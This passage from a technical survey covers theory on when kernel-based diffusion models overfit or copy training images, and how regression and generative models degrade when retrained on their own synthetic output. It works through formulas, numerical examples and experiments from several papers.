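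The table applies the gradient-descent formulas of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues to isotropic data with a signal share a_t² = 0.9 and a noise share h_t = 0.1. The kernel is k(x) = x + x⁴/12, which they use in a simulation. The test loss is the average of ‖√h_t s(x_t) + z‖²/d, which is 0.9 for the true score and 1 for a score of zero.

| Training time T/d | 1.5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
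| Training loss, n = 2d | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Test loss, n = 2d | 0.91 | 1.07 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 9.0 |
| Test loss, n = 10d | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 2.6 | 8.9 |

In a typical direction, the model takes a time of about d to learn the sample covariance and shrink it usefully. The test loss then comes close to 0.9 but does not reach it, because the sample covariance differs from the true one. Fitting the offsets takes a time of about 180n, so with five times as many images, the loss starts to rise about five times later.

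When the training time T grows as a power of d with exponent greater than 1, the training loss vanishes and the test loss converges to a_t²/h_t = 9. The remaining error is the image multiplied by a_t/√h_t.

The learned score approaches the empirical score, whose test loss is 18, only at training times beyond every power of d. At a new noised image, the empirical score points to a single training image. The error is the difference between two unrelated images, which are nearly orthogonal, so the squared error is about twice the squared norm of one image. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues prove this test loss in the limit of infinite training time, after projecting the denoiser's output onto a bounded set that contains the training images. Without that projection, the test loss can diverge.

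### Why the sampler misses the training images

A score can have a large test error without leading to copies, because the offsets act only on inputs close to a training image. The closeness x of two inputs is defined here as their inner product divided by d. In the isotropic example, x is 0.9 for two noised copies of the same image. For an independent input and a noised training image, it is typically 1/√d, or 0.018 at d = 3,072, and even the closest of 10,000 training images reaches only about 0.07. The nonlinear part of the kernel, x⁴/12, is 0.055 at x = 0.9 but about 0.000002 at x = 0.07.

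Generation starts from noise that is independent of the training images. As long as the path stays nearly orthogonal to all of them, the score along it is linear, and a linear score keeps the path Gaussian and nearly orthogonal to the images. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues make this argument rigorous by proving that the KL divergence between the distributions of whole paths under the linear and the trained score tends to zero.

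The generated distribution is therefore approximately Gaussian for a given training set, even if the data are not. Its covariance follows from a differential equation. Let g_t(s) be the slope of the learned score along a sample eigenvector with eigenvalue s. The variance V of the samples in that direction satisfies

dV/dt = −2(1 + 2g_t(s))V − 2,

solved backwards from V = 1 at high noise. This makes the generated covariance a function of Σ̂, so it has a deterministic equivalent, as the square root in the linear sampling map does.

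If the score matched the sample covariance, the variance V would end at s, as it does for a linear denoiser. With the overfitted slope −1/h_t, V instead ends close to h_t, so samples have a variance of only 0.002 if the sampler stops at t = 0.001. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues regard this as a form of benign overfitting because the model does not copy its training set. But once the score is overfitted at every noise level, the model generates almost nothing except the mean image.

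The theorem about sampling paths requires several conditions:

- The data must satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality with a fixed constant. This limits the variance in every direction, so it excludes data whose leading directions hold a fixed share of the total variance, as they do in images.
- The kernel function must be very close to linear near zero.
- The sampler must stop at a fixed positive noise level.
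- The training time may grow no faster than d^(1+c), for some c below 1/6.

At d = 3,072, d^(7/6) is only about 3.8d, which is shorter than most of the times in the table. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues attribute this limit to their method of proof and expect the result to hold for longer. The absence of copies is therefore only expected at all polynomial times, although the behaviour of the test loss is proved over much of that range.

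### A finite number of noise draws

*First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies the same kind of kernel model with a finite number m of noise draws per image. The model's training depends on the matrix of kernel values between all nm noised inputs. For m > 1, the linear equivalent of this matrix has a term that connects the noised copies of the same image. This term is not in El Karoui's expansion.

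When n is much larger than d, two groups of d eigenvalues determine the learned score. The larger ones are of order nm/d, and their eigenvectors follow the principal directions of the data. The smaller ones, which are absent when m = 1, are of order m, and their eigenvectors contain the differences between noised copies of the same image. Overfitting therefore takes longer than learning by a factor of order n/d, as in the two theories with unlimited draws.

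Without a ridge, the second group also causes a bias that more data do not remove. For isotropic data and small t, the squared bias is of order 1/t² for any n/d. With the best ridge, it is of order (d/(nt))² and vanishes as n/d grows.

Larger training sets let the model learn higher-degree parts of the score, each on its own timescale. If n lies between d^k and d^(k+1), the part of degree ℓ takes time of order d^(ℓ−1), in units where the linear part takes time of order 1. Overfitting still takes n/d, which is longer than any of these.

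Urfin and colleagues tested the spectrum on CelebA faces, using the kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They kept only the r largest eigenvalues, which has much the same effect as stopping training early. The r needed for realistic faces hardly depended on n, while the r at which copying began was proportional to n. In the copying test, however, they started the sampler from noise vectors used in training. The fitted paths from those vectors lead back to particular training images, so copying is easier than from fresh noise.

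The two groups of eigenvalues also remained throughout the training of an ordinary U-Net, whose features do change, on 256 faces with eight noise draws each. During this training, the share of copies rose from 0 to 86%. In another run, a ridge equal to the 256th eigenvalue prevented copying for 10,000 steps and did not raise the test loss. Without the ridge, about half the samples were copies. This supports the link between the small eigenvalues and copying, but it does not show that the ridge has to be exactly this large.

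### When memorisation begins

In all three theories, overfitting starts n/d times later than learning, up to a constant factor. Bonnaire and colleagues and Urfin and colleagues call this starting point the memorisation time, because the learned score then begins to approach the empirical score around the training images. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues describe it only as overfitting and reserve "memorisation" for generated samples that copy training data, which in their theory appear at training times beyond every power of d. Much of the disagreement between the theories is therefore about whether to measure memorisation by the score or by the samples.

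The face experiments show that this accounts for only part of the disagreement. The U-Nets' samples became copies of training images after about 300n steps, fairly soon after the losses separated. If the kernel theory described these networks, copying should have taken much longer to appear.

One possible reason is that faces vary mostly in a few directions. If nearly all the variance were spread equally over 20 directions, two unrelated images would typically have a closeness of about 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, on a scale where an image has closeness 1 to itself. Sampling paths would then come much nearer to the training images than in the isotropic example. Convolutional layers, which compare small patches instead of whole images, could have a similar effect, as could changes in the features during training. The experiments do not separate these explanations.

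Real networks can overfit without copying their training data. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kaiser and Kollmann on diffusion models that overfit their training loss but still generate new images.

The two 2026 theories also describe the end of training differently. Urfin and colleagues state that a kernel model can fully reproduce its training set only if n grows faster than every power of d, whereas Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues reach the empirical score with n of order d. The results probably differ because the limits are taken in a different order. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues keep n and d fixed while the training time goes to infinity, but Urfin and colleagues let d grow first.

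### Score error and sample quality

The kernel model also shows that a lower score error does not always mean better samples. In the isotropic example, the overfitted score has a test loss of 9 and generates images close to the mean. The empirical score has a test loss of 18, but every sample it generates is a real training image.

Bias also differs between scores and samples. Urfin and colleagues point out that a generator that copies its training set has no bias in its distribution. Averaged over possible training sets, its samples follow the true data distribution exactly. Its error is all variance, because each training set gives a different generator. The score of this same generator has a large bias.

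When training is stopped early, the stopping time that minimises the score error may not give the best samples. Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues compared three schedules of training times on Gaussian data with d = 720 and n = 800, where 504 directions had variance 17/12 and the other 216 had variance 1/36. One schedule minimised the test loss separately at each noise level, another used the same training time at every level, and the third varied the time exponentially between the best times for the highest and lowest noise. When the sampler stopped before reaching the lowest noise level, a schedule with a higher score error could give a slightly lower KL divergence. This fits the earlier observation that the test loss and FID of U-Nets reach their minima at different times.

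### Getting past the Gaussian limit

When n is of order d, this kernel model can generate no more than a Gaussian approximation to the data, at least for the training times covered by the proof. This is because the kernel compares whole images through a single inner product, which in high dimension captures only their covariance. The class of functions is large enough, since with enough training the model can represent the empirical score exactly.

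Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues name feature learning and architectural structure, such as locality, as ways past this limit. The limit also might not apply to truly low-dimensional data. They expect larger samples, with n growing like a higher power of d, to add non-Gaussian structure step by step, but have not proved this for the generated distribution.

Locality helps because each image contains many small patches. A 32 by 32 greyscale image has 900 patches of 3 by 3 pixels, so 10,000 images give nine million examples in nine dimensions. Neighbouring patches overlap, so these examples are not independent, but a model that works on patches still has far more data per dimension than one that compares whole images. It can therefore learn nonlinear structure even if its features stay fixed.

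The convolutional kernel of Urfin and colleagues has fixed features of this kind and generates recognisable faces. Linear models also produce face-like images at this resolution, so the faces do not prove that the kernel goes beyond the Gaussian limit.

Feature learning is harder to analyse because the kernel changes during training. Existing exact results are for small networks, such as two-layer denoisers with trained weights.

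## Retraining generators on their own output

As generated text and images spread across the web, new models increasingly train on them. Model collapse is the decline of models trained on data that earlier models produced. This decline is easiest to calculate in regression, where the model generates only the labels and the inputs are still real data.

### Errors that add up

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe (2024), in *Model Collapse Demystified*, begin with least squares without a ridge and n > d. The first fit, β̂₁, uses real labels wᵀx + ε. Each later round draws n fresh inputs, labels them with the previous fit, adds new label noise of variance τ² and fits again. Since n > d, the new fit recovers the previous rule exactly, apart from the noise:

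β̂_{k+1} = β̂_k + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The errors from different rounds are independent and have mean zero, so their squares add. For Gaussian inputs each round contributes τ²d/(n − d − 1), whatever Σ is, and after k fits

excess error ≈ k τ²γ/(1 − γ).

At n = 2d, each round adds about τ² to the excess error, so the tenth fit has an excess error of about 10τ². In the earlier example with |w|² = 1 and τ² = 0.25, the fifth fit is worse than always predicting zero. Larger samples slow the growth. If the k-th round uses kn examples, its contribution is proportional to 1/k when n is much larger than d, and the total grows only like log k.

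When n < d, the rule shrinks even without label noise, because the smallest-norm fit keeps only the part of the previous rule that lies in the span of the n training inputs. If the data are isotropic and every round uses fresh inputs, each round multiplies the rule's squared length by n/d, so ten rounds at n = d/2 leave about a thousandth of it. If every round reuses the same inputs, the rule stops changing after the first round, and the error stays at |w|²(1 − n/d).

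### Why the last model needs a larger ridge

Suppose k rounds of least squares, each with n₀ > d examples, have produced the labels for a final ridge regression on n examples. The final model then learns from the rule w + δ, where the accumulated error δ has covariance kτ²Σ⁻¹/(n₀ − d). Ridge regression turns δ into Σ̂(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹δ, and the two-point equivalent gives the resulting extra error:

[kτ²/(n₀ − d)] · [df₂ + κ² Tr(Σ + κI)⁻² · df₂/(n − df₂)].

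For isotropic data with |w|² = 1, τ² = 0.25, n = n₀ = 2d and nine earlier rounds, the total excess error without a ridge penalty is 2.5. The best penalty for real labels, λ = 0.125, lowers the error to 1.74. The best penalty for these synthetic labels, λ ≈ 2.7, lowers it to 0.77, which is not far below the error of 1 from predicting zero.

Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe tested the theory with kernel regression on MNIST. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the labels had noise of variance 1. When the labels came from earlier rounds of retraining, the test error stopped falling as the sample grew.

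### A fixed share of synthetic labels

Most training sets mix real and synthetic data. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, give a share q of the n examples labels from the wrong rule w + δ, and the rest real labels. Let c² be the average squared difference between the two rules' predictions. With unlimited data, least squares returns the average rule w + qδ, whose excess error is q²c². For finite n > d, the formula is

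excess error ≈ τ²γ/(1 − γ) + [q² + q(1 − q)γ/(1 − γ)] c².

If the share of synthetic data stays fixed, more data cannot reduce the error below q²c². The paper calls this strong model collapse. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) finds the same lower limit for averaged stochastic gradient descent.

With a ridge, the calculation needs a new deterministic equivalent. Write Σ̂ as a real part plus a synthetic part Σ̂_s. The contribution of δ then contains the product

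Σ̂_s(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹Σ̂_s,

and the standard two-point formula does not cover it, because Σ̂_s contains only some of the examples in the resolvents. Dohmatob and colleagues calculate the traces of such products with linear pencils and free probability. If δ has covariance Δ with the same eigenvectors as Σ, the extra error is

q²[1 + (1 − q)v] Tr[ΔΣ³G²] + qv Tr[ΔΣ((1 − q)Σ + κI)²G²],

where G = (Σ + κI)⁻¹ and v = df₂/(n − df₂). The effective ridge κ is the same as for real data, because synthetic labels do not change the inputs.

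According to the paper's abstract, even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. In the formula, though, a 1% share gives an error floor of only 0.0001c². With τ² = 0.25 and c² = 1, the error from label noise stays above that floor until n reaches about 2,500d, whereas with a 50% share it reaches the floor at n = 2d. A small share therefore matters only when the sample is very large or the synthetic labels are very inaccurate.

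Synthetic labels can help when the sample is small. Suppose they come from a generator fitted to 2d separate real examples, so that c² = τ². Adding 2d synthetic labels to 2d real ones lowers the excess error from τ² to 0.67τ², but adding 20d synthetic labels to 20d real ones raises it from 0.05τ² to 0.28τ².

### Model size

To study model size, Dohmatob and colleagues regress on p random combinations of the coordinates, as Bach does. Without a ridge, the extra error from δ diverges at p = n, as do the usual bias and variance. They find that larger models generally suffer more from inaccurate synthetic labels, but that this can reverse beyond p = n. In simulations with d = 600 and n = 500, the largest models did best with accurate synthetic labels, and models of intermediate size did best with inaccurate ones.

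They also trained two-layer networks on MNIST, with synthetic labels from another network. Whether or not the first layer was trained, the test error levelled off as the training set grew unless the synthetic share was close to zero. Wider networks did worse when trained on synthetic labels alone.

In a language experiment, Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on short stories, some of which an earlier GPT-2 had written. With synthetic stories included, test loss fell more slowly but kept falling throughout the experiment. On synthetic stories alone, models with 18 and 24 layers did better than a 12-layer model below 10 billion training tokens (word pieces) and worse beyond 30 billion. The researchers suggest that the larger datasets exceed the interpolation threshold. This explanation fits only loosely, since even the largest model has 204 million parameters, far fewer than 10 billion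 tokens.

### Keeping the old data

The errors grow without limit in the first calculation because each round discards the data from earlier rounds. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, keep the data from every round, so the k-th model trains on the n real examples and k − 1 synthetic batches of the same size. They prove that the test error of least squares then stays below a bound that does not depend on k.

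The reason is easiest to see when n is much larger than d. Let z_j be the error that the noise in the j-th batch would cause in a fit to that batch alone. The k-th fit averages the rules behind its k batches and adds the average of their noise errors. Its error is z₁ in the first round, z₁ + z₂/2 in the second and z₁ + z₂/2 + z₃/3 in the third. Each new batch enters with weight 1/k, so

excess error ≈ (τ²d/n)(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²).

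The sum approaches π²/6 ≈ 1.645. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) finds the same factor in a wider class of models.

The error stays bounded even as the synthetic share approaches 100%, but this does not contradict *Strong Model Collapse*, which holds c² fixed as n grows. Here the synthetic labels come from models trained on the same n real examples, so c² stays close to τ²d/n and shrinks as n grows.

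The two papers also judge success differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues require only that the error stay bounded as the rounds continue. After ten rounds, the model has ten times as much data as the first fit but an error 1.55 times as large, which counts as collapse if more data is expected to reduce the error. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use the term, notes that the same regression collapses under some published definitions but not others.

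Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both policies on neural networks. For language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on children's stories, the test loss rose from round to round when synthetic data replaced the old data, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The loss of a diffusion model that generates molecular shapes also stayed nearly constant over eight rounds with accumulated data. With replacement, most of the increase in its loss came in the first synthetic round, whereas the loss in linear regression grows steadily. For variational autoencoders trained on CelebA faces, accumulation only slowed the decline in quality, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

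### Adding fresh real data

Fresh real data can keep errors from building up. Suppose each round trains on a share q of labels from the previous model and a share 1 − q of new real examples. The previous model's error then enters with weight q², and when n is much larger than d the excess error settles at

τ²d / [n(1 − q²)].

For q = 1/2 this limit is 1.33τ²d/n, compared with 2τ²d/n for training once on the real half alone. Dohmatob and colleagues also derive this limit, but in their simulations repeated mixing did worse than the real data alone. Reusing the same real examples in every round would explain the difference, because their noise then enters every round and raises the limit for q = 1/2 to 2.67τ²d/n.

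If the quality of the synthetic examples is fixed, giving them less weight does not remove the error floor. With total weight α on the synthetic part of the loss, the estimate converges to w + αδ as the sample grows, so the best α tends to zero.

Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2025), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, find the best weights for repeated mixing when d > n. They keep the inputs fixed and give each input a new real label in every round. The model then trains on ω times the real label plus 1 − ω times the synthetic one. For the smallest-norm exact fit, the bias is the same as with real labels alone, and the contribution of label noise changes by the factor

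[ω² + (1 − ω)²] / [ω(2 − ω)].

This factor is lowest at ω ≈ 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, where it also equals 0.618. At this value, synthetic labels remove 38% of the noise contribution because the previous fit preserves an average of real labels from many past rounds. In the ridge regression cases Garg and colleagues study, the best weight on the real labels is at least one half.

Filtering synthetic data with a verifier that rejects bad examples also adds information. *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data* (2024) uses random matrix theory to calculate how a classifier's accuracy depends on the quality of the generator and the verifier. The results on strong model collapse do not rule out gains from filtering, since a good filter lowers both the synthetic share and c².

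### From labels to samples

A diffusion model generates whole examples, so retraining also changes the inputs. A linear denoiser fitted to n examples generates a Gaussian whose covariance is the sample covariance Σ̂. If the next model trains on n samples from that Gaussian, its covariance is an estimate of Σ̂, which adds a second round of sampling error. For isotropic data, the average eigenvalue stays at 1, but the average squared eigenvalue rises by γ = d/n in every round. At n = 10d, ten rounds raise it from 1 to 2, as does a single fit at n = d. The variance concentrates in fewer directions, and at n = 10d the geometric mean of the eigenvalues falls by about 5% per round.

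Garg and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues' result that the covariance shrinks to zero if such rounds of retraining continue indefinitely at a fixed sample size. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives a criterion for avoiding collapse in repeated Gaussian estimation as the real data vanish.

Recent work on retraining nonlinear diffusion models uses other mathematics. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) show in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* that the distribution drifts even if every model learns the score perfectly, because samplers stop at a small positive noise level. Each round leaves a little noise in the samples, and the next model learns it as part of the data. If a fixed share 1 − q of each round's training data is fresh real data, the distribution converges to a mixture of increasingly noised versions of the true one.

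Expanding the density in Hermite polynomials shows what is lost. In the limit, retraining multiplies the degree-ℓ part by

(1 − q)a^ℓ / (1 − qa^ℓ),

where a is the factor a_t at the stopping time t. With 10% real data and t = 0.001, 98% of the degree-2 part, which includes the covariance, survives, but only 83% of the degree-20 part. If the stopping time shrinks to zero over the rounds, the accumulated drift disappears.

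Fresh data also limit how long errors in the learned score last. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the bound on the accumulated error multiplies each past squared error by q² per round, as in regression. With 10% real data, a squared error from nine rounds earlier has 15% of its original weight. Experiments on Fashion-MNIST show the same pattern, and with 90% real data only the latest round matters.

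### A denoiser that learns its features

Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025), in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*, analyse a denoiser whose first layer changes during training:

D(u) = bu + (1/√d) W φ(Wᵀu/√d).

The matrix W has one column per hidden unit and appears in both layers. The strength of the skip connection, b, is also trained. The number of hidden units stays fixed as n and d grow in proportion. The data come from a mixture of Gaussians whose centres lie in a low-dimensional space.

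The analysis does not use deterministic equivalents. Stochastic gradient descent uses each example only once, so the data at each step are independent of the current weights. In high dimension, a few averages then describe the training, such as the inner products of the columns of W with each other and with the cluster centres. These averages follow deterministic ordinary differential equations. The sampler is nonlinear only within the space spanned by the columns of W, and it generates an isotropic Gaussian in all other directions.

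The model with one hidden unit, trained on data from two clusters, learns to generate both clusters. Cui and colleagues also trained a model with two hidden units on Gaussian data with the same covariance as images of handwritten sevens. It learned one principal direction and later a second, but its samples varied much less than the data. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generator reproduces only part of the variety in its training data.

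The skip connection causes the loss. It multiplies every direction by the same number, which after long training depends only on Λ, the average variance of the data. When the input is half image and half noise, as in this experiment, that number approaches 2Λ/(1 + Λ). Images have many directions with little variance, so Λ is small. For example, with Λ = 0.1 the skip connection multiplies by 0.18, whereas the best linear factor for a direction of variance 10 is 1.82, and two hidden units cannot make up the difference.

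The generated distribution again has the form the theory requires, so the same equations describe a second model trained on the first one's samples. In the example with sevens, the second model's samples vary even less and have lost all meaningful structure. Unlike in the regression models, more samples would not prevent this, because the architecture causes the error. Cui and colleagues suggest fixing b at a large enough value instead of training it.
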